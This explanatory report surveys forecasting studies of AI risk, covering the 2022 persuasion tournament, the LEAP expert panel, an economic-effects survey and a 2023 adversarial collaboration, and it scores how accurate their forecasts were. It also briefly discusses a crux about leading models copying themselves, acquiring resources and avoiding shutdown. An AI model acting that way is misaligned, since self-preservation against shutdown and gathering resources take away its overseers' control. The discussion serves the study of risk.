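The organizers also asked about priorities, in surveys before and after the tournament. Participants divided an extra $10,000 among existential risks, and then the time of 100 extra researchers. They also divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk.

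The superforecasters' answers make sense if they were considering what others already spend. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, about twice their figure for AI, which was a good reason to give nuclear risk the largest share when nobody had spent anything. They may have thought AI was more neglected when deciding where the next $10,000 should go in the real world.

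The two groups disagreed widely about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe but mostly agreed that AI should come first. The expected death tolls help explain why. Even the superforecasters' 2.13% implies at least 17 million expected deaths, and the experts' 12% implies at least 96 million, so someone who ranks risks by expected deaths could use either figure and still put AI near the top. But participants were dividing money only among existential risks, so they didn't have to choose between preventing a catastrophe and preventing discrimination.

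### Which beliefs differed

The two groups made fairly similar forecasts of how fast AI would improve. The organizers defined advanced AI by a long list of capabilities. The experts' median date for it was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts predicted that an AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters predicted 2050.

The two groups disagreed much more about what AI would do to the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger suggested that someone could expect very capable AI and still expect companies and regulators to introduce it gradually.

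After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to forecast extinction by 2100 again, this time assuming that certain developments would happen by 2070. This resembles the test for the belief share, except that both sides adopt the same view about an earlier step instead of the same probability of the final harm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can cheaply do all human work, or that changes the economy as much as such AI would.

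| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |

On a logarithmic scale, assuming that AGI will arrive by 2070 narrows the gap between the two groups by less than a fifth, while assuming explosive growth halves it. In percentage points, each assumption widens the gap. Only 23 experts answered the conditional questions, so one or two people could have moved these medians, and the experts oddly rated explosive growth as less dangerous than AGI. Still, the answers fit the other forecasts, and most of the disagreement seems to have been about what happens once very capable AI exists.

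The participants' written arguments were about factual questions, though some of these concerned how governments and companies will behave, which AI experts do not obviously know more about than anyone else. More worried participants expected fast progress, doubted that developers could make AI systems share human aims, and thought companies would deploy risky systems anyway because they were useful. Less worried participants expected progress to slow down and humans to refuse to use systems that looked dangerous. Several teams pointed out how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One noted that about 10,000 people are thought to live in uncontacted tribes, twice the number of survivors needed for the event not to count as extinction. Karger cautioned that research assistants had picked out these themes from a huge amount of text.

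### How much the wording mattered

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose answers fell between those of the two groups. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed them the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in odds. The medians fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

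The second AI figure is 600,000 times smaller than the first, a much larger difference than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters. Some of the drop may have occurred only because people wanted to say "very unlikely". When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest remaining probability. Karger also recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

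As of 2024, nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most of the experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller for them and still change the results a great deal. The background material on AI also gave participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

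Both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, which suggests that they use small numbers in much the same way. If the experts had been careless with small probabilities, or had exaggerated every danger out of caution, they would probably have given a higher figure here too. But scientists know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so forecasters could start from the same data. Either habit would have less effect where good data exist, so it could still have affected the forecasts for AI.

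### Four months of argument

In the private first round, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points but shrank by only about a sixth on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all the change in percentage points came from the experts.

Karger was reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this result. It is statistically significant only if every forecast is independent of the others, and the forecasters had been talking to each other for months. News about AI safety may also have reassured some of the experts. Half the experts left before the end, so it is hard to know how much forecasts would have changed if everyone had stayed, though Karger thought those who left wouldn't have changed their minds much.

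Some exchanges made no progress. An expert would cite the risk estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would ask why anybody should trust one philosopher's opinion. In others, one person pointed out a fact the other had missed, and the other changed their forecast. Karger, who followed the debate as an administrator, thought some of it was excellent and some of it sounded like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

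Participants had similar complaints. One said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also said that his teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could ever handle such a complicated subject. A superforecaster would have preferred to discuss a few cruxes, such as when AI would become dangerous, rather than 59 questions.

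If the debate was poor, participants may have failed to converge only because they never really heard the other side. Karger replies that critics can say this about any study, and that no earlier study had got experts and superforecasters to engage so much with these risks. He accepts that the tournament should have had fewer questions and more structure. In 2023 the institute ran a smaller debate about AI alone, and the two sides still changed their views very little, which makes the format a less likely explanation.

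### Worry about everything, and worry about the distant future

People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. These threats have different causes, so the correlation suggests that something more general affected the forecasts.

A belief about the world could explain why people who rated one risk high tended to rate the others high too. Someone who thinks governments usually handle emergencies badly has reason to expect a pandemic, a nuclear crisis and a dangerous AI system all to end badly. AI could also connect the threats directly, by helping people make pathogens or by destabilizing relations between nuclear powers. Or some people may just be gloomier than others. Karger said he could not tell these explanations apart. Caution about missing a danger would produce the same pattern, because someone who raises one estimate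 for that reason would probably raise the others.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, adds that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI's long-term risks.

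Four months of sharing arguments changed little, which would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. Karger and colleagues say this is easier to explain if the participants were boundedly rational, meaning that they had limited time and attention and took shortcuts. They may, for example, have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Forecasters have less reason to avoid this when a question is about 2100 rather than next year, because they won't soon be embarrassed if they are wrong.

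This explanation fits the results, but so do others. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the early part of an exponential curve looks almost flat. People who expect AI progress to accelerate and people who expect it to level out could therefore honestly agree about the next two years and disagree about the next eighty. If people's values influence their probability estimates, the influence should also be strongest where no result will ever expose it. Sceptics have as little reason to worry about being proved wrong in 2100 as the people they disagree with, so the same bias could have kept their forecasts too low.

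Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This would support the superforecasters' estimates if people who are good at this task also forecast risks to 2100 more accurately, but nobody knows whether they do. The superforecasters did better than the experts at the task only because they were better at predicting each other. They were no better at predicting the experts' forecasts, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

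### The accuracy check in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

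| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress, the experts by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had predicted 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

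In these examples, the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual.

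The superforecasters were more wrong about AI up to 2025, but that is not a clear reason to trust them less about 2100. The institute found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, with all the correlations close to zero. Forecasting a benchmark score also takes different knowledge from forecasting whether governments would contain a dangerous system.

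The superforecasters' conditional answers support the same conclusion. If the surprises had convinced them all that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction would, by their own estimates, have risen from 0.225% to about 1%, still only a sixth of the experts' figure on the same assumption. They could have been badly wrong about the speed of AI progress and still have disagreed with the experts about its consequences.

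More of the tournament's forecasts can be checked in 2030. The experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. The institute has since begun regular surveys of what experts expect from AI, which are a better guide to current opinion than the 2022 forecasts.

Some critics think governments should not rely on any probability of this kind. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a state that burdens people, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that a sceptic could accept, and that none of the estimates in the debate provides one. The essay does not object to such forecasts as academic research. Karger replies that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down. He suggests trying both groups' numbers to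 see whether the decision changes. When the economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, the answer depended heavily on whose forecasts he used.

### Who the experts were

About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers of the movement's forum could respond to the invitation *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* by filling in a form about their views on existential risk. Since effective altruists often treat such risks as a moral priority, the sample probably had a higher proportion of worried experts than their professions do. A commenter in the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* concluded that a full survey of AI experts would produce a lower median.

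Karger raised the opposite possibility, that the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend months forecasting them, which would make the sample less worried than experts in general. He was not very concerned about this, because the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier research. A 2022 survey of published AI researchers found a median estimate of a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines come to outperform people. But that question had no deadline and covered more than extinction. Only 17% of those invited took part, so worried researchers may have been overrepresented there as well.

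The superforecasters weren't a random sample either. Three superforecasters declined to take part, telling Karger that they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters' median was too high and the true gap was larger. On the other hand, the forum commenter said that several strong forecasters, including Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record, gave much higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

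The link to effective altruism makes the gap harder to interpret, even if it did not bias the medians much. People may join the movement because they already think extinction is likely, or they may come to think so because of what they read and whom they meet in it. They may also adjust their estimates upward because they care more about future generations. Comparing experts who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't would show whether the movement's members gave higher estimates, but not why.

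The tournament also cannot represent the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. Superforecasters come from many occupations and earned the name by accurately predicting things like elections and the price of gold, not for any view that society should deal with discrimination first. The organizers looked for experts on catastrophic risks and did not report separate results for people who study bias or surveillance. Researchers such as Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell might give an AI catastrophe a lower probability than the superforecasters did, or they might give it a higher one and still object to the attention it gets.

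## Expert forecasting panels in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organized the 2022 tournament, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of the same people that will run for at least three years. Most of its experts work on AI or its economic effects, and few were chosen for an interest in catastrophe. Because everyone gets the same questions, the panel can show whether professions differ in what they expect from AI.

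### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first three monthly surveys, or waves. The 339 experts who completed at least one wave were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also took part.

The researchers wanted experts whom a policymaker would be likely to consult, so they invited highly cited computer scientists and economists, staff of companies that build leading AI models, and researchers at think tanks. By a deliberately broad definition, about 14% of the people on their original list had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of those who responded. When Murphy and colleagues gave respondents with these ties less weight to match the original list, the overall results hardly changed.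 But those results were about AI progress, and the adjustment might matter more for forecasts of catastrophe.

Each wave has five or six questions. Experts give probabilities for events and low, middle and high estimates for quantities such as AI's share of electricity use, and they explain their reasoning. They earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

### Differences between professions

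Murphy and colleagues compared the four professions on 14 questions whose answers clearly indicate more or less AI progress. One was about scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and another was about the share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars. Many questions required several figures for several dates, so there were 68 forecasts in all. Comparing each of the six pairs of professions on every forecast gives 408 comparisons.

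For each comparison, the researchers ran a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to be higher than the other's. Differences were statistically significant at the 5% level in 32 comparisons, or 7.8%. If the professions had identical views, chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences.

Individual experts still disagreed widely. When asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of them gave a probability of 30% or less, and another quarter gave 81% or more. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved when the survey began. An expert's profession is a weak predictor of whether their estimate will be high or low.

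The test could have missed moderate differences, because each profession had only about 60 to 120 members. The 32 significant results are also somewhat more than expected by chance, but many of them come from the same question asked about different dates, so it is unclear whether the excess reflects real differences.

A bigger limitation is that the 14 questions covered only AI's future capabilities, use and overall impact. None was about the probability of a catastrophe or the number of people biased software will harm, so two professions could agree on all 68 forecasts and still expect very different harms.

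The panel also does not identify AI ethicists, lawyers, sociologists or philosophers as groups, although some of its members may belong to them. Seventy-five of the policy researchers work at just 17 organizations. These include the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, and the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, which study the social effects of AI and data. The policy group's median does not show any disagreement between these organizations. The results are good evidence that economists and computer scientists do not expect AI to advance at very different speeds, but they do not establish whether safety researchers and ethics researchers differ on this.

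### Forecasts of harm in 2026

The panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

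The threshold is far lower than in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters were much less worried than experts. Someone can easily believe both that AI will cause a deadly accident and that it will almost certainly not kill hundreds of millions of people. The threshold also equates 50 deaths with $100 billion, whereas the Delphi study paired that sum with a million deaths.

Experts and superforecasters were more likely than the public to expect a major harm event, but they were also more positive about AI overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. The public may have been less positive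 partly because fewer of them expected benefits. About 49% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 73% of experts.

The ninth wave also repeated the 2022 question about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time, the institute asked for one probability assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI.

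| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 10% for rapid progress is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming anything about progress. The two studies recruited different people, so the gap may reflect which experts each study invited rather than a decline in experts' concern.

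The institute's summary gives catastrophe medians only for the experts as a whole. Without equivalent figures for superforecasters or a breakdown by profession, readers can't tell whether the gap from 2022 persists or whether economists consider catastrophe less likely than computer scientists do. But the institute's chief executive wrote in the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that superforecasters and specialists have so far been "relatively aligned" on the risks of AI in biology and cybersecurity, which are only two of the possible routes to a catastrophe.

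The wave covered one everyday harm, cybercrime. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

These answers show how a belief about AI progress can change a ranking without any change in values. The forecast probability of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, while forecast cybercrime losses are only about 1.5 times as high. Someone who ranks risks by expected harm should therefore give catastrophe about 3.3 times as much priority relative to cybercrime if they expect rapid progress than if they expect slow progress. This figure is rough because the two forecasts are for different dates. There were no comparable questions about discrimination or privacy, the harms that AI ethics researchers write about most.

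### Separating pace from consequences

Conditional questions like these can split a disagreement about catastrophe into two parts: how fast AI will progress, and what will happen if it does. If progress is either slow or rapid, an expert's overall probability of catastrophe should be

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow).

Two invented experts, Hana and Igor, both accept the panel's median probabilities of catastrophe for 2100, which are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is not. Hana gives rapid progress a 60% chance, so her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. Igor gives it a 10% chance, so his is 2.8%. They disagree only about the pace of progress, so their estimates would match if Igor came to share Hana's view of it.

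Jules agrees with Igor about pace but thinks rapid progress would bring a 50% chance of catastrophe. Jules's total probability is therefore 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%, the same as Hana's. A survey that recorded only the total would show Hana and Jules as agreeing. If AI then progressed rapidly, Hana's probability would rise to 10% and Jules's to 50%.

The formula also means that different views about the pace of progress can explain only a limited amount of disagreement. Anyone who accepts the panel's two medians will get an estimate between 2% and 10%, whatever they think about progress up to 2030. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, they must also disagree about something other than pace.

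The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so the 2% for slow progress includes the chance that progress speeds up later in the century. Two experts who agree about the consequences of AI might still give different figures for the slow scenario because they disagree about how fast AI will progress in the 2040s.

The panel's written explanations suggest a real disagreement about consequences. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

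People with the same forecasts could still disagree about what to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports results from the tenth wave, which covered benefits. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. If that difference lasted from 2050 to 2100, it would amount to more than 55 million lives. The extra eight percentage points of catastrophe risk imply at least 64 million expected deaths.

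These totals are too rough to show which is larger. A world with rapid progress would also differ from a slow one in other ways, so the forecasts don't measure the effect of speeding up AI. Two people who accepted both figures could still easily reach opposite conclusions if one cared most about patients medicine could save and the other about the future a catastrophe could destroy.

### The study of AI's economic effects

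In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used conditional questions to measure how much disagreement comes from each source. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only about 2.5% of the economists and AI specialists they contacted took part.

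The researchers described three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

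The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI specialists give similar overall forecasts, but when both groups assume the same rapid AI progress, the specialists expect much more growth. The professions may therefore disagree about the consequences of AI even when their overall forecasts are close. Karger and colleagues caution that differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

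The researchers then compared how much of the forecasts' variance (a standard measure of spread) came from different views about AI progress and how much from different views about its economic effects. Each respondent had given low, middle and high forecasts, both overall and for rapid progress, and the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers. From these distributions and the respondent's probability of rapid progress, they calculated what the respondent's answers implied for the case where progress is not rapid.

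Economists disagreed mainly about AI's effects. This contradicts an earlier analysis by Cunningham (2025), who concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

Rough arithmetic with the published figures shows why the pace of AI progress matters so little to the growth forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If they all accepted the median growth forecasts, going from 6.7% to 20% would raise expected growth by only about 0.15 percentage points. By comparison, if an economist gave rapid progress a 14% chance but thought it would bring 7% growth instead of 3.5%, her overall forecast would be about half a point higher.

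One reason for caution is that between 11% and 21% of economists, depending on the question, gave answers that could not all be true together. The method also assumes that everyone pictures the same scenario. If one economist imagines weaker AI than another when reading the description of rapid progress, the analysis will count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues found some support for this assumption in the written explanations, which mostly discussed topics such as slow adoption, demographics and government policy.

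Growth is also different from catastrophe, but participants in the 2022 tournament showed a similar pattern. The two sides stayed far apart even when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Both studies suggest that better forecasts of AI progress would leave much of the factual disagreement unresolved.

The economic study also shows how far people's preferences can depart from the forecasts a survey collects. The median economist expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or on the share of adults in the labour force, yet 62.3% of economists supported it. They expected a government job guarantee to bring more people into the labour force than any other policy on the list, but only 13.7% supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. The economists must have been considering something else, which could have been a value, such as protecting people from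 sudden poverty, or another factual belief, such as how much a job guarantee would cost.

### How the panel's forecasts have done

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the panel's second-wave survey between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040.

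It took about a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

One such result can't refute a 20% forecast, because events with that probability happen one time in five. The timing makes the panel's forecast look worse, because if the 20% is spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030, the chance of a solution in the first year was only about 4%.

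In their explanations, experts who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Most of those who gave low probabilities did not mention his statement. One cited the president of the institute that awards the prize, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about such problems.

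The panel also underestimated AI on FrontierMath. The median expert expected a best score of 75% by 2030 on the benchmark's three easier tiers. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the fourth and hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Both of these misses are in mathematics, where AI has advanced especially quickly, so they may not be typical of the panel's forecasts. Both also concern the pace of AI progress, and nothing has yet tested the panel's forecasts of what rapid progress would do to the world. Readers who now expect rapid progress can still use the conditional forecasts, taking 10% instead of 2% as the experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100.

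Panel members had begun to revise their views before these results. In the first and eighth waves, they rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

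The gap between the two groups therefore halved in nine months. In 2022, four months of argument had narrowed the gap on extinction only slightly on a logarithmic scale. Events may bring forecasters together more than arguments do, at least on questions about how important AI will be. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, 2047, was slightly earlier than the experts' 2050, whereas in 2022 it had been 14 years later. The two surveys defined AGI differently, so this comparison is approximate.

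### A correction to the first report

In its first report, released in November 2025, the institute said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress up to 2030 would best match the rapid scenario. Readers on an online forum pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel's own members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

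The researchers asked the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Even then, the institute can count the panel's votes and reward accurate predictions.

A predicted share of votes can be far from the forecaster's own probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%. Some respondents probably misread the question and gave their own probability instead, so the 23% is likely a mixture of both kinds of answer.

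The mistake affected one question out of 18 and doesn't change the comparison of professions much, but it is still a reason to check how the institute worded a question before relying on a headline. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, made a similar complaint about the fifth wave in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It said the institute's blog post had called superforecasters "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability and left out qualifications that were in the full report.

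The economic study has a milder version of the same problem. Karger and colleagues asked how likely it was that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match, so respondents had to consider how the panel might err. Suppose two economists both expect a panel to report rapid progress 90% of the time if it has happened and 20% of the time if it hasn't. If their own probabilities of rapid progress are 10% and 60%, they should answer 27% and 62%. Their 50-point disagreement would shrink to 35 points in the results, and the study would underestimate how much economists disagree about the pace of AI.

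## Structured debates and analyses of experts' arguments

Forecasting panels collect estimates from hundreds of people, but only short explanations of them. Two other projects examined the reasoning more closely. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people with opposite views on AI catastrophe question each other for eight weeks. Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyze what hundreds of podcast guests had said about AI, and contrasted Kuyda's and Huberman's arguments about AI companions. Both projects traced most of the disagreement to different expectations about AI, but neither was well suited to finding disagreements about values.

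### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents practise stating each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The institute tried this because months of argument in the 2022 tournament had hardly narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, and critics suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the detailed results. *Risk Analysis* later published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

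The organizers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organizers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved these participants.

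In April and May 2023 the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a private forum and in one-on-one video calls, during which each person had to summarize their opponent's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

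The concerned group began with a median of 25% and ended at 20%, while the sceptics went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 7% on a logarithmic scale. Some of this narrowing had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously.

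The two sides also disagreed about a less extreme outcome. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, their median probabilities were 32% and 1%, so their disagreement was not just about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

Forum readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the organizers had picked the sceptics for their scepticism. Failing to persuade them is weaker evidence about the arguments than failing to persuade randomly chosen superforecasters. One reader replied that the much broader group in the 2022 tournament had barely changed their minds either. That is a reasonable answer, but the 2023 medians still come from 22 selected people and don't show how common either view is.

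### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the organizers proposed about 250. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. For each question, they gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. Together with their overall forecast, these two numbers determine the probability of catastrophe if the event does not happen.

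One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR (a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the answers of two participants, whom the organizers call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
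| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between them and a no would narrow it. To weigh these two possibilities, the researchers combine Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into a single probability of 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap after the answer is then

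0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

That is about one percentage point less than the current gap, a reduction of a little under 5%. The researchers report 5.35% because they measure disagreement with a logarithmic formula instead of subtracting one percentage from the other. They ranked all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant by their score on this question, and Blake and Yael were the middle pair. For 49 of the pairs, no other question scored higher.

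### Why one of the best cruxes closed so little

Yael should expect the METR question to leave the gap unchanged on average. With her 31.5% probability of a yes, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as today. If she expected the evidence to lower her estimate on average, she would already have lowered it. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, so the expected narrowing comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely a yes is.

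A really good crux is a question on which two people expect different answers but agree on how high the risk would be given each answer. In an imaginary example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI brings explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. They will agree almost completely about the risk once they know whether the growth has happened.

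The participants disagreed about how likely explosive growth was by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. They also disagreed about what it would mean. Ten of the 22 would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried and four would not change their forecasts. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Learning whether it had happened would slightly increase the typical pair's disagreement about catastrophe.

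Because the sceptics start with low estimates, they also cannot consistently expect to raise them much. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to a discovery that would raise that estimate to 1%. One event the sceptics named as alarming was AI killing people on two separate occasions, with more deaths the second time. This would raise their median estimate to 1.3%, but they gave it only about a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030.

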